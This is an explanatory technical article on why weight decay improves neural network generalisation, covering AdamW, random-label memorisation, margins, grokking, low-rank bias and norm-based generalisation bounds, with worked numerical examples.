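# Why weight decay helps neural networks generalise: weight norm, circuit efficiency and maximum margin

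## What weight decay is and why its benefit needs explaining

Weight decay is a small addition to neural network training that shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction of its value at each step. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Generalisation, the network's performance on data from the same source that was not used in training, is what matters in use, and weight decay often improves it. Weight decay is routine in image classification and, as *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) notes, in language model training. Why it helps is still in dispute, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural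 Networks* (2026) acknowledges that a full understanding is missing.

### The penalty and the update

Write θ for the vector of all parameters and L(θ) for the training loss. The weight norm ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ: square every parameter, add the squares, take the root. Weight decay usually enters as a penalty on this length,

L_λ(θ) = L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where λ sets the strength. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, by an amount that the learning rate η controls. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so one step on the penalised loss is

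θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ)
= (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ).

The second line shows the weights literally decaying. Each update multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, then takes the ordinary gradient step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the factor is 0.99995. A weight whose loss gradient was always zero would shrink to about 37% of its starting value in 20,000 steps, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps counteracting the decay.

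The two descriptions come apart for Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate √v of how large that parameter's gradients typically are. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam divides the shrinkage as well. With m for the running average of the gradients, and leaving out small corrections, the two possible updates are

Adam with a penalty: θ ← θ − η(m + λθ)/√v
AdamW: θ ← θ − ηm/√v − ηλθ.

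If two parameters both equal 1, but one has typical gradients of size 10 and the other of size 0.1, the penalty in the upper formula shrinks them by ηλ/10 and 10ηλ respectively, a hundredfold difference despite their equal size. The lower formula shrinks both by ηλ. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* to avoid this uneven shrinkage. They proved that no penalty coefficient reproduces true decay when an optimiser rescales different parameters differently, and they reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image datasets from the change. (Their λ is the fraction removed per step, which is ηλ here.) AdamW is now a common choice for language models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value.

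### The classical reason

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, explained why decay should help in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the model has two weights and the only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). The gradient changes only the sum of the weights, so their difference keeps its random initial value, which causes errors on new inputs. With a little decay, the difference shrinks exponentially towards zero, while the training example keeps the sum close to 2. Training ends near (1, 1), the fitting solution with the smallest norm. In general, decay removes the components of the weight vector that the data do not determine, and Krogh and Hertz state that the smallest-norm solution is best on average.

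Their other result concerns noise. Let the targets contain random errors of variance σ². Along a given direction in weight space, let u be the component of the true weights and let a measure how strongly the training inputs vary along it. The expected squared error in that component at the end of training is

(λ²u² + σ²a) / (λ + a)².

Without decay, this error equals σ²/a, which is very large where the inputs hardly vary, because the model fits noise there. With very strong decay, it approaches u², because the model has learned nothing. The error is smallest at λ = σ²/u², whatever the value of a. The best amount of decay therefore increases with the noise in the targets and decreases with the size of the true weights.

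For networks with hidden layers, the argument holds only in a small neighbourhood of a solution. Krogh and Hertz acknowledged that they could not prove the smallest-norm solution was the best one there, and appealed to Ockham's razor instead. They tested weight decay on a network of about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words. Decay clearly lowered the squared error on new words, but it reduced the share of wrong phonemes by less. They also concluded, as was commonly believed at the time, that one should not expect a non-linear network to generalise well when it has more weights than training examples.

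### Networks that can memorise and still generalise

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) showed that expectation to be wrong in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits, without any penalty. Thirty-two hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more, and it did not rise even when the parameters outnumbered the examples. In a further experiment, weight decay gave a slight additional improvement.

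*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a standard image network can memorise its whole training set. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard image networks on it without retuning. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. Trained on the real labels, which it could also have memorised, the same network classified up to 89% of new images correctly.

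The obvious candidate explanation was regularisation, the general name for measures such as weight decay that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Zhang and colleagues switched these measures off one at a time. The cropping in the table is a form of data augmentation in which the network trains on randomly shifted cut-outs of each image. Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales the signals inside the network.

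| Network on CIFAR-10 | Random cropping | Test accuracy with weight decay | Test accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | yes | 89.05% | 89.31% |
| Inception | no | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | no | 83.00% | 82.00% |
| AlexNet | yes | 81.22% | 79.66% |
| AlexNet | no | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | no | 53.35% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | no | 50.39% | 50.51% |

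The accuracies are out of date, but the gap between the last two columns still matters. It never exceeds 1.6 percentage points, and in two rows the network without decay is slightly more accurate. The table gives one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so gaps of a quarter of a point are weak evidence in either direction.

Weight decay helped more on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10. With no augmentation and no other regulariser, a larger Inception network scored 67.18% with weight decay and 59.80% without. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, put the ImageNet gain in this experiment at one or two percentage points, which fits the CIFAR-10 results better. Even without weight decay, the network scored far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so most of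 its generalisation did not depend on weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". The runs without any regulariser support the claim that it is not necessary. Networks that memorised random labels with weight decay switched on support the claim that it is not sufficient. The ImageNet network, trained with weight decay and another regulariser, still fitted 91% of its random training labels. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on the random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay.

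Neither half of this conclusion implies that weight decay does nothing. When the labels follow a pattern, a penalty on the weight norm may favour learning the pattern because memorising takes larger weights, even if the same network can memorise random labels. The random-label test cannot rule this out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the result similarly, arguing that it rules out explanations based on the architecture alone but leaves room for norms, margins and the bias of the algorithm. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) objects to treating the matter as a mystery peculiar to neural networks, since a simple polynomial model can also fit noise and still predict well. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't settle what weight decay contributes.

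The use of weight decay in large language models has since made its benefit harder to explain. These models often pass over their training data only about once, which leaves little opportunity for overfitting, yet their developers still use weight decay. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image network for a fixed 5 million steps on datasets of between 10,000 and 5 million images, so training ranged from 500 passes over the data to one. Weight decay improved test error at both extremes, even though single-pass training left no gap between training and test performance for it to close.

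### Implicit bias, margins and the scale of the weights

If networks generalise without a penalty, something else must lead training to the good solutions among the many that fit. This is usually called implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to end at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without a penalty term favouring them. In the two-weight model above, gradient descent starting at (0, 0) with no decay increases both weights at the same rate until they reach (1, 1), the smallest-norm solution. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, surveys proven results on implicit bias in larger models. Many of the results for classifiers concern margins.

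A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. If a picture of a cat gets 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse, the correct class leads by 2. The network's output margin is the smallest such lead across the training examples. A large output margin seems to indicate a confident and reliable fit, but a network can easily increase its margin without making the fit more reliable.

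Consider a network of three layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Between layers it applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and it has no biases (constants added inside a layer):

f(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)).

Doubling every weight doubles the first layer's output, and ReLU preserves this factor because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). The second layer has doubled inputs and doubled weights, so its output is 4 times what it was, and the final scores are 8 times what they were. The cat picture now gets 40, 24 and 8. The lead has grown from 2 to 16 and the weight norm has doubled, but the ranking of the classes is the same for this and every other input.

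A network with this property is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its parameters by any positive c multiplies its output by c to the power L, for some fixed L. For bias-free ReLU networks L is the number of layers, 3 in the example. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, remove the effect of scale by dividing the output margin by ‖θ‖ to the power L, which gives the normalised margin. If the lead of 2 is the smallest in the training set and the norm is 10, the normalised margin is 2/10³ = 0.002 before the doubling and 16/20³ = 0.002 after it. The normalised margin changes only when the direction of θ changes, and Lyu and Li proved that gradient descent tends to increase it even without weight decay.

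The doubling example also shows that the weight norm alone cannot determine accuracy, since for any homogeneous network of norm 10, another of norm 1,000 has exactly the same accuracy on every dataset. Even in linear models, a smaller norm does not always come with a smaller error. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits with the smallest-norm solution of a linear problem and found a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images differently, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Because the two solutions used different input features, a small norm could still be best for a given set of features, but the norm alone is not enough to predict generalisation. If the size of the weights matters, it must matter relative to something else, such as the margin that a given norm achieves, or through its effect on the rest of training.

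### Grokking

Much of the recent argument about weight decay concerns grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, observed it on very small tasks. In one, they trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic with remainders, 3/5 = 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves remainder 3 after division by 97. The network was trained on half of all such equations, with every number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and tested on the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed for 100,000 steps, then climbed, and came close to perfect only after almost a million.

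The task is a good test bed because networks memorise long before they generalise, and weight decay has a strong effect on the results. In a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other interventions. Decaying the weights towards their random starting values instead of zero also helped, but less. They inferred that the benefit comes only partly from small weights suiting such tasks. But networks can also generalise without weight decay. The famous million-step run used none, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports perfect test accuracy on modular addition without it, for a small network trained on 80% of the table.

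### The candidate explanations

The oldest explanation, following Krogh and Hertz, is that a small weight norm limits the network to simple functions. A more recent one concerns circuits, the mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into scores. A circuit that computes the general rule may reach a given score with less weight norm than one that memorises, and weight decay would then favour it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found in *Omnigrok* that training loss plotted against weight norm is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped, which suggests that networks generalise best at intermediate norms. Another explanation, from margin theory, is that networks generalise because training finds solutions with a large normalised margin, with or without weight decay. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and instead helps by changing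 the training dynamics, for instance by maintaining the random noise in training steps.

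## Which solution weight decay selects among those that fit the data

A network with more parameters than training examples usually has infinitely many parameter settings that fit the data perfectly. In the two-weight model above, those settings lie on a straight line, and weight decay moves the weights along it to the point of smallest norm. A neural network's solutions lie on a curved surface of many dimensions, so the same conclusion needs a proof, which two recent papers provide for small λ. Neither paper proves that a solution of small norm predicts well, which depends on what a small norm implies about the function the network computes.

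### Fitting first, shrinking afterwards

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analysed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under weight decay the parameters then move with velocity

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ.

Training provably splits into two phases as the weight decay coefficient λ goes to zero. During the first, the loss gradient is far larger than the decay term λθ, so the parameters θ follow almost the same path as they would without decay. This path ends where the loss gradient is zero, which in a large network is usually one point on a surface of equally good solutions.

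In the second phase, the loss gradient has vanished and only the weak pull λθ towards the origin remains. Part of this pull points off the surface, but the loss gradient pushes the parameters back as soon as they leave it. Nothing opposes the part that points along the surface, so the parameters drift along it in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. Their speed is proportional to λ, so the drift takes a time of order 1/λ. With λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 100,000 steps. Boursier and colleagues offer this delay as an explanation of grokking.

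The drift may not end at the smallest norm on the surface. For small λ, training ends close to a KKT point of the problem "minimise ‖θ‖² on the surface", where, to first order, no small move along the surface reduces the norm. On a curved surface, this point can be a local minimum, with a much smaller norm possible elsewhere, or even a saddle point. The point that training reaches depends on where the first phase ended, and therefore on the random initial weights.

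The proof requires the loss to have three well-behaved derivatives and the training path without decay to stay bounded. The surface must be smooth and consist of local minima, and the loss must curve upwards at or above some fixed positive rate in every direction off it. ReLU networks fail the derivative condition because ReLU has a corner at zero. Classifiers that separate their training classes perfectly fail the boundedness condition, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. The theorem therefore applies mainly to regression, the prediction of numbers. It also assumes nothing about where the data come from, so it cannot guarantee that a smaller norm lowers the test error.

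Musat (2025) independently proved a similar result in *The Geometry of Grokking* and removed some of the doubt about whether the zero-loss set is a smooth surface. If a smooth network has at least as many parameters as there are target values, for almost every set of targets the zero-loss set has no singular points, such as places where it crosses itself. Musat also showed that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the parameters approach it, which is why the loss does not interfere with movement along the set.

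### Learning to add from one example

Musat illustrated the theory with a linear model that has three inputs and three weights,

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

The three-weight model has one training example, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and target 3. Training starts from the weights (0, 3, −3). As in the two-weight model, the loss gradient is the same for each weight, so the first phase adds 1 to each and stops at (1, 4, −2), which fits the example. From then on, the loss holds the sum of the weights at 3 while decay shrinks the differences between them by a factor of e^(−λt). The last column of the table gives the model's output for the inputs (2, 5, 1), which sum to 8.

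| Stage | Weights | ‖θ‖² | Output for (1, 1, 1) | Output for (2, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 3, −3) | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| End of first phase | (1, 4, −2) | 21 | 3 | 20 |
| 1/λ later | (1, 2.10, −0.10) | 5.4 | 3 | 12.4 |
| 3/λ later | (1, 1.15, 0.85) | 3.0 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Limit | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The model learns to add any three numbers correctly after training on a single sum, although for a fixed λ the weights settle slightly below 1 because a tiny error in the fit is needed to balance the decay. Musat ran this experiment from four starting points, and each time the weights first reached the plane of perfect fits, then moved straight across it to (1, 1, 1). In a two-input version, smaller values of λ gave a closer fit but delayed generalisation.

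The example works because addition happens to be the smallest-norm rule that fits. If the true rule had been "three times the first input", the training example would have been the same, and training would again have ended at the weights (1, 1, 1). The model would then output 8 for the input (2, 5, 1), but the right answer would be 6. Weight decay helps only to the extent that the true rule has a small norm in the chosen model.

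Real training does not use infinitely small steps, so Musat also tested the theory on small two-layer ReLU networks that learned modular addition. At each step, Musat compared the actual change in the parameters with an estimate of the direction along the zero-loss set that reduces the norm fastest. The two agreed best while test performance was rising. This supports the theory in the phase of training that matters most for generalisation, but only for small networks on a task known to be sensitive to weight decay.

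### What the norm costs a single unit

In a linear model the norm is easy to interpret, because each weight is the effect of one input. In a network with two layers, the effect of a hidden unit depends on a product of weights. Let w be the vector of weights coming into the unit and a the weight going out of it. The unit contributes a·ReLU(w·x) to the output and, leaving out the factor λ, adds

½(a² + ‖w‖²)

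to the penalty. Take a unit with a = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1, which has a penalty of ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. Now halve a and double w. Since ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), the contribution to the output is exactly the same for every input, but the penalty has fallen to ½(4 + 4) = 4.

No further rescaling can lower it. The square (|a| − ‖w‖)² is never negative, and expanding it gives

½(a² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |a|·‖w‖,

with equality when |a| = ‖w‖, that is, when the two layers are balanced. Rescaling changes the left side but never the product on the right, which is 4 in both versions of the example.

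Weight decay produces this balance during ordinary training. Gradient flow on the loss alone leaves a² − ‖w‖² unchanged, because enlarging either a or w by one per cent has the same effect on the output. Decay multiplies this difference by e^(−2λt) after time t. In the example, the difference starts at 16 − 1 = 15 and falls to about 2 by time 1/λ, which is also the timescale of the drift along the surface of solutions.

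### From squared weights to few active units

Once every unit is balanced, the penalty on the whole network is the sum of the products |a|·‖w‖ over its units. Statisticians call a sum of sizes like this an L1 penalty, and use it instead of a sum of squares when they want most coefficients to be exactly zero.

Suppose two hidden units can together produce a required output of 1. Per unit of strength, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0.8. If training adjusts only the outgoing weights and penalises their squares, the combination with the smallest penalty uses both units, with strengths of 0.61 and 0.49. Squaring penalises a single large weight heavily, which favours dividing the output between the units. If training adjusts both layers, the penalty is the sum of the strengths. Using the first unit alone then gives a penalty of 1, and using the second for any share of the same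 output increases the penalty, so the second unit shrinks to zero. The explanation in terms of efficient circuits relies on a similar comparison of output per unit of norm.

Weight decay therefore has nearly opposite effects in the two kinds of model. In the linear model it replaced (1, 4, −2) with the evenly spread (1, 1, 1), whereas in a two-layer network it tends to concentrate the function in a few hidden units. A linear programming argument shows that a network of any width has at least one smallest-norm solution with no more active units than there are training values to fit. For example, a network with a million hidden units that fits ten numbers can reach its smallest norm with ten or fewer active units.

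### Functions with few bends

When a network has a single input, the functions with a small norm are those whose slope changes little in total. A unit a·ReLU(wx + b) is flat on one side of a point and sloped on the other, so it adds one kink to the graph. The slope changes there by |a|·|w|, which is exactly the unit's penalty after balancing if the penalty excludes the bias b. The network's penalty is then the sum of the sizes of these changes.

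Suppose the training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). One function that fits them is zero up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 to the second point and then stays flat. Its slope changes by 1 twice, for a total of 2. Another function rises with slope 3 to a height of 1.5 at x = 0.5, falls with slope −1 to the second point and then stays flat. The sizes of its slope changes are 3, 4 and 1, for a total of 8. Both functions fit the data, but weight decay favours the first because its total is smaller.

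*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese et al., 2019) established this for networks of unlimited width. The norm needed to represent a function f of one input depends on the integral of |f″(x)|, which measures the total bending of its graph. The formula also corrects for the overall slope, because a straight line has no bends but still needs units to produce it. The number of units does not appear in the formula, so even a very wide network can compute only functions with little total bending if its norm is small. This is a concrete version of the old idea that small weights limit a network to simple functions.

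*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extended the formula to functions of many inputs. The weight norm needed to represent such a function combines its bending in all directions, and counts fine detail more heavily as the number of inputs d grows. The paper proves that this norm is finite if the function has more than d + 1 derivatives of finite total size. That condition is very demanding for an image with thousands of pixels, but some functions that don't meet it also have a finite norm.

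A function with little total bending can still have many kinks. A slope that rises from 0 to 1 in a single kink involves the same total bending as one that rises in a hundred small kinks, so the smallest-norm solutions can include smooth curves as well as broken lines. Boursier and colleagues rightly say only that such solutions "are believed" to have few kinks, citing Savarese and colleagues and later work by Parhi and Nowak.

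Their own experiment produced such a solution. They trained a network of 100 hidden units, with λ = 0.001, on ten points from a sum of three ReLU units. By time 1, the network fitted the points almost perfectly but predicted poorly between them. By time 100,000, it fitted them just as well with a much lower norm, its graph had few kinks, and its test error had dropped. The two-phase theorem does not cover ReLU networks, so this is evidence that the behaviour extends beyond the proof. But the chosen target was itself built from three kinks, which suits weight decay, as addition did in Musat's example.

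### Low rank in theory

Balancing has a related effect on whole matrices of weights. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along different directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A matrix of rank one sends every input to a point on a single line. If a network multiplies two matrices U and V with no ReLU in between, the smallest penalty ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) for a given product is the sum of the product's singular values, known as its nuclear norm. This is another L1 penalty, on singular values instead of units, and it tends to push the smaller ones to zero, which lowers the product's rank.

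Boursier and colleagues tested this on matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table. They generated a 20 × 20 table of rank 3, revealed half of its entries, and fitted them with a product of matrices of rank at most ten. By time 1, the product fitted the revealed entries well, but all its singular values were large and its predictions for the hidden entries were wrong. From about time 100, all but three of the singular values decayed towards zero, and by time 10,000 the product matched the true table. The theory covers most of this drift but not its end, because the proof excludes degenerate points on the surface of solutions, and these include low-rank solutions with balanced factors.

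Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards better generalization*, proved a low-rank result for two-layer ReLU networks that minimise squared error by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Each example's contribution to the gradient for the first-layer matrix has rank one. Suppose that training reaches a point where the total gradient, decay included, is zero for every possible batch. Swapping one example in a batch for another then changes nothing, so all examples must contribute the same rank-one matrix. The weight matrix has to cancel this contribution through decay, so it is a multiple of the same matrix and has rank one as well. (The rank can be two if the strength of decay varies between examples.)

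The condition is unrealistic, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so they also consider the case where every batch gradient has a norm of at most ε. The weight matrix then lies within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix, where B is the batch size. This bound is loose. In their experiment on Californian house prices, B was 16 and batch gradient norms reached nearly 12. Even with λ = 1, the strongest decay they tried, the bound allows a distance of about 384, while a random matrix of the same size with entries of around 0.1 has a norm of only 26. The theorem shows a tendency towards low rank but does not explain the ranks they measured.

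Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, studied networks of any depth that separate two classes with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. They assumed only that training has reached a stationary point of the penalised loss, where the pull of decay and the loss gradient cancel. If the network is linear, every weight matrix at such a point has rank one. For networks with ReLU they proved a weaker statement about the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its norm. The ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank one and smaller when many directions matter. In a three-layer network without biases, its average over the layers is at least

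√λ / L(θ)^(5/12).

With λ = 0.0001 and a training loss of 0.0001, the average ratio must be at least 0.46, so a few directions dominate. With the same λ and a training loss of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.03. A square matrix of width 100 always has a ratio of at least 0.1, so this minimum adds no information. The result is informative when the network fits its data closely or the decay is strong.

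Weight decay can be too strong, however. In a network with several layers, the output is a product of one factor per layer, so small weights give extremely small outputs, while the penalty falls only with the square of the weights. The penalty therefore dominates near zero. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori show that above some value of λ, any reduction in the loss is smaller than the penalty it adds, so the best solution is to set every weight to zero, and the network outputs zero for every input. For three layers and inputs of length at most 1, their inequality puts this value of λ at about 0.25.

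### Low rank in experiments

Experiments agree with the direction of these results. Chen and colleagues measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.03, although the rank is 4. In a network trained on 9,000 images of handwritten digits, the stable rank of the first layer fell from 600 to about 1 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 1. On the house prices, which have only eight input features, the matrix had nearly full rank for λ up to 0.01 and a stable rank close to 1 for λ of 0.1 and above.

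They also report that strong decay gave the best generalisation, but measured generalisation as the gap between test error and training error. A network that outputs the same number for every input would have almost no gap, yet its predictions would be useless. On the house prices, stronger decay narrowed the gap but raised the training error, so the narrower gap alone does not show that the predictions improved.

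An experiment by Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also found only a loose link between rank and good prediction. They trained small networks on labels that followed a rapidly oscillating function of the input. As λ increased, the weight matrices came closer to rank one, even where the networks misclassified many of their training examples. Weight decay can thus lower the rank without any useful learning. The researchers also found low stable ranks in public language models, including GPT-J (about 6 billion parameters), but they had no copies trained without weight decay for comparison, so they could not isolate its effect.

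*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports controlled comparisons on larger tasks. An image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model were each trained with four strengths of decay, including zero. The thesis tracks effective rank, which measures how evenly the total is spread across the singular values. In all four systems, stronger decay lowered the effective rank until the norm of the weights collapsed. The strength at which the norm collapsed differed between architectures and tasks.

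Moderate decay could improve performance over no decay. Models trained with very strong decay had much lower rank but still generalised, until the decay was so strong that performance broke down. The thesis suggests that tasks differ in the rank they need. A language model has to store facts about rare words, which may be impossible at low rank, whereas sorting images into ten classes may need few directions.

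Deleting the smaller half of the singular values from nearly every matrix left performance close to that of the full model, so performance depends mostly on the larger ones. Networks trained on random labels also ended with higher effective rank in their middle layers than networks trained on the true labels. Memorising seems to need more directions than learning a pattern, which would explain how pressure towards low rank could favour learning the pattern. Both findings are correlations, and neither rules out that weight decay improves generalisation in some other way and lowers the rank as a by-product.

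### When low rank and small norm conflict

Low rank can also arise without a small norm when training has no penalty, as Razin and Cohen (2020) showed in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. Earlier researchers had conjectured that gradient descent on a product of matrices implicitly fills in a table's missing entries so that the completed table has the smallest possible nuclear norm. Razin and Cohen constructed completion problems in which, with probability at least one half over the random start, fitting the known entries drives every norm of the completed table towards infinity while its rank essentially falls towards the minimum.

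A two-by-two table shows how this can happen. The known entries are 1 in the top right, 1 in the bottom left and 0 in the bottom right, and the missing entry is z. An exact fit has determinant z·0 − 1·1 = −1, whatever the value of z. Suppose the matrices being multiplied start out balanced and their product has a positive determinant. Gradient flow cannot change the determinant's sign, so training can approach an exact fit but never reach one. If the bottom right entry has reached 0.01 and the other two known entries are correct, a positive determinant requires 0.01·z > 1, so z must exceed 100. As the error shrinks further, z grows without limit. The table then has one very large singular value and one close to zero, so it is nearly rank one.

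No norm can explain this outcome, since every norm is smaller for a table with finite entries than for one whose entries grow forever. Razin's thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), proposes that the implicit bias of such models is better understood as a tendency to minimise rank. The proof concerns products of matrices with no ReLU between them, so it is uncertain how far it applies to ordinary networks.

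The same table shows that weight decay does not always favour low rank. The two-phase theorem requires a bounded path, so it does not apply to the runs in which z grows for ever. But among the exact fits, the penalty is still smallest for the one whose singular values have the smallest sum. That sum is √(z² + 4), which is smallest at z = 0, where both singular values equal 1. The exact fit with the smallest weight norm is therefore also the one furthest from rank one.

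## Generalisation bounds built on weight norm and margin, and how they fared in tests

The results so far describe which solution weight decay selects, but not how large its error on new data can be. A generalisation bound is a theorem that a network's test error is at most its training error plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If that term increases with the size of the weights, the bound gives a reason to prefer small weights.

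### Why counting parameters fails

For a network fixed in advance, the error rate on n examples is typically within about 1/√n of the true error rate. This guarantee does not hold for a trained network, because training chooses the network after seeing the examples, and the chosen network may fit them by luck. The usual remedy is to prove uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, the training error is close to the true error for every network in some set at once, including the one training chooses. The guarantee gets weaker as the set gets richer.

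The number of parameters is a simple measure of richness. One standard bound based on it grows as depth times width divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) note in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. For five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 training images, this comes to about 21. An error rate can never exceed 1, so a bound of 21 does not restrict it.

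Zhang and colleagues' networks could memorise random labels, so a guarantee for all networks of that architecture has to allow for one with perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy. A more careful count would not change this. A useful bound has to cover a smaller set of networks, and limiting the size of the weights is one way to define that set.

### From the number of weights to their size

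This works well for linear models. If the weight vector has length at most M, the inputs have length at most B, and the model fits every training example with margin γ, the second term is roughly MB/(γ√n). With M = 10, B = 1, γ = 1 and n = 10,000, it is about 0.1, however many weights the model has.

Peter Bartlett proved a result of this kind for two-layer networks in a 1996 paper and published a longer account in 1998. He argued that generalisation depends more on the size of the weights than on the size of the network. His analysis measures a layer by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. A unit with 10 incoming weights of 0.1 and a unit with 1,000 incoming weights of 0.001 both have a sum of 1, so the extra connections add almost nothing to the bound. For deeper networks, most later bounds of this type grew exponentially with the number of layers.

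### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the bound that most later tests examine. Take a network with L layers and weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, and choose any margin γ > 0. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small allowance for unlucky samples, the bound is

test error ≤ F(γ) + B·R / (γ√n),

R = (s₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L) · [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

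F(γ) is the share of training examples on which the correct class leads by γ or less, n is the sample size, and B is the typical length of an input. Each sᵢ is the spectral norm of Wᵢ, its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The product of the spectral norms therefore limits how much the output can change when the input changes.

The square bracket is a correction term. To compute bᵢ, take the length of each unit's incoming weight vector and add these lengths over the layer. The ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is 1 if only one unit in the layer has non-zero weights, and it equals the width if Wᵢ is the identity matrix. (For networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, bᵢ can measure the distance from the identity instead of from zero.)

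The proof replaces the infinite set of networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network in the set gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. A small difference in the first layer's output can grow by a factor of s₂ in the second layer, s₃ in the third, and so on. When the product of spectral norms is large, the list therefore needs more networks to keep the outputs close, and a longer list is more likely to contain a network that fits the training data by luck.

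Suppose a network has ten layers, each with spectral norm 2. The product of these norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The correction term is at least 10^(3/2), about 32, so R is at least 32,000. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 10 and 50,000 training examples, the second term is at least 14. Reducing it to 1 would take more than 10 million examples. Real layers also have many active units, which makes the correction term far larger. Bounds of this kind therefore usually exceed 1.

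Dividing by the margin is necessary because R depends on the scale of the weights. In the three-layer network described earlier, doubling every weight multiplies both the margin and the product of spectral norms by 8, so the ratio R/γ stays the same. Bartlett and colleagues observed the same effect when they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with every regulariser removed. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing by the margin removed this growth.

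The margin alone was no better. Networks trained on true labels had similar margins to those trained on random labels before normalisation, but clearly different margins after it.

### Less dependence on depth

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, used the Frobenius norm of each layer, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This is the norm closest to what weight decay penalises, since the squared Frobenius norms of all the layers add up to ‖θ‖². An earlier bound multiplied the product of these norms by 2^L, because its proof removed one layer at a time and introduced a factor of 2 at each ReLU. Golowich and colleagues carried out the same steps inside a logarithm, where the factors of 2 add instead of multiplying. This replaced 2^L with a factor that grows roughly as √L. For ten layers, the factor fell from 1,024 to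 about 4.7.

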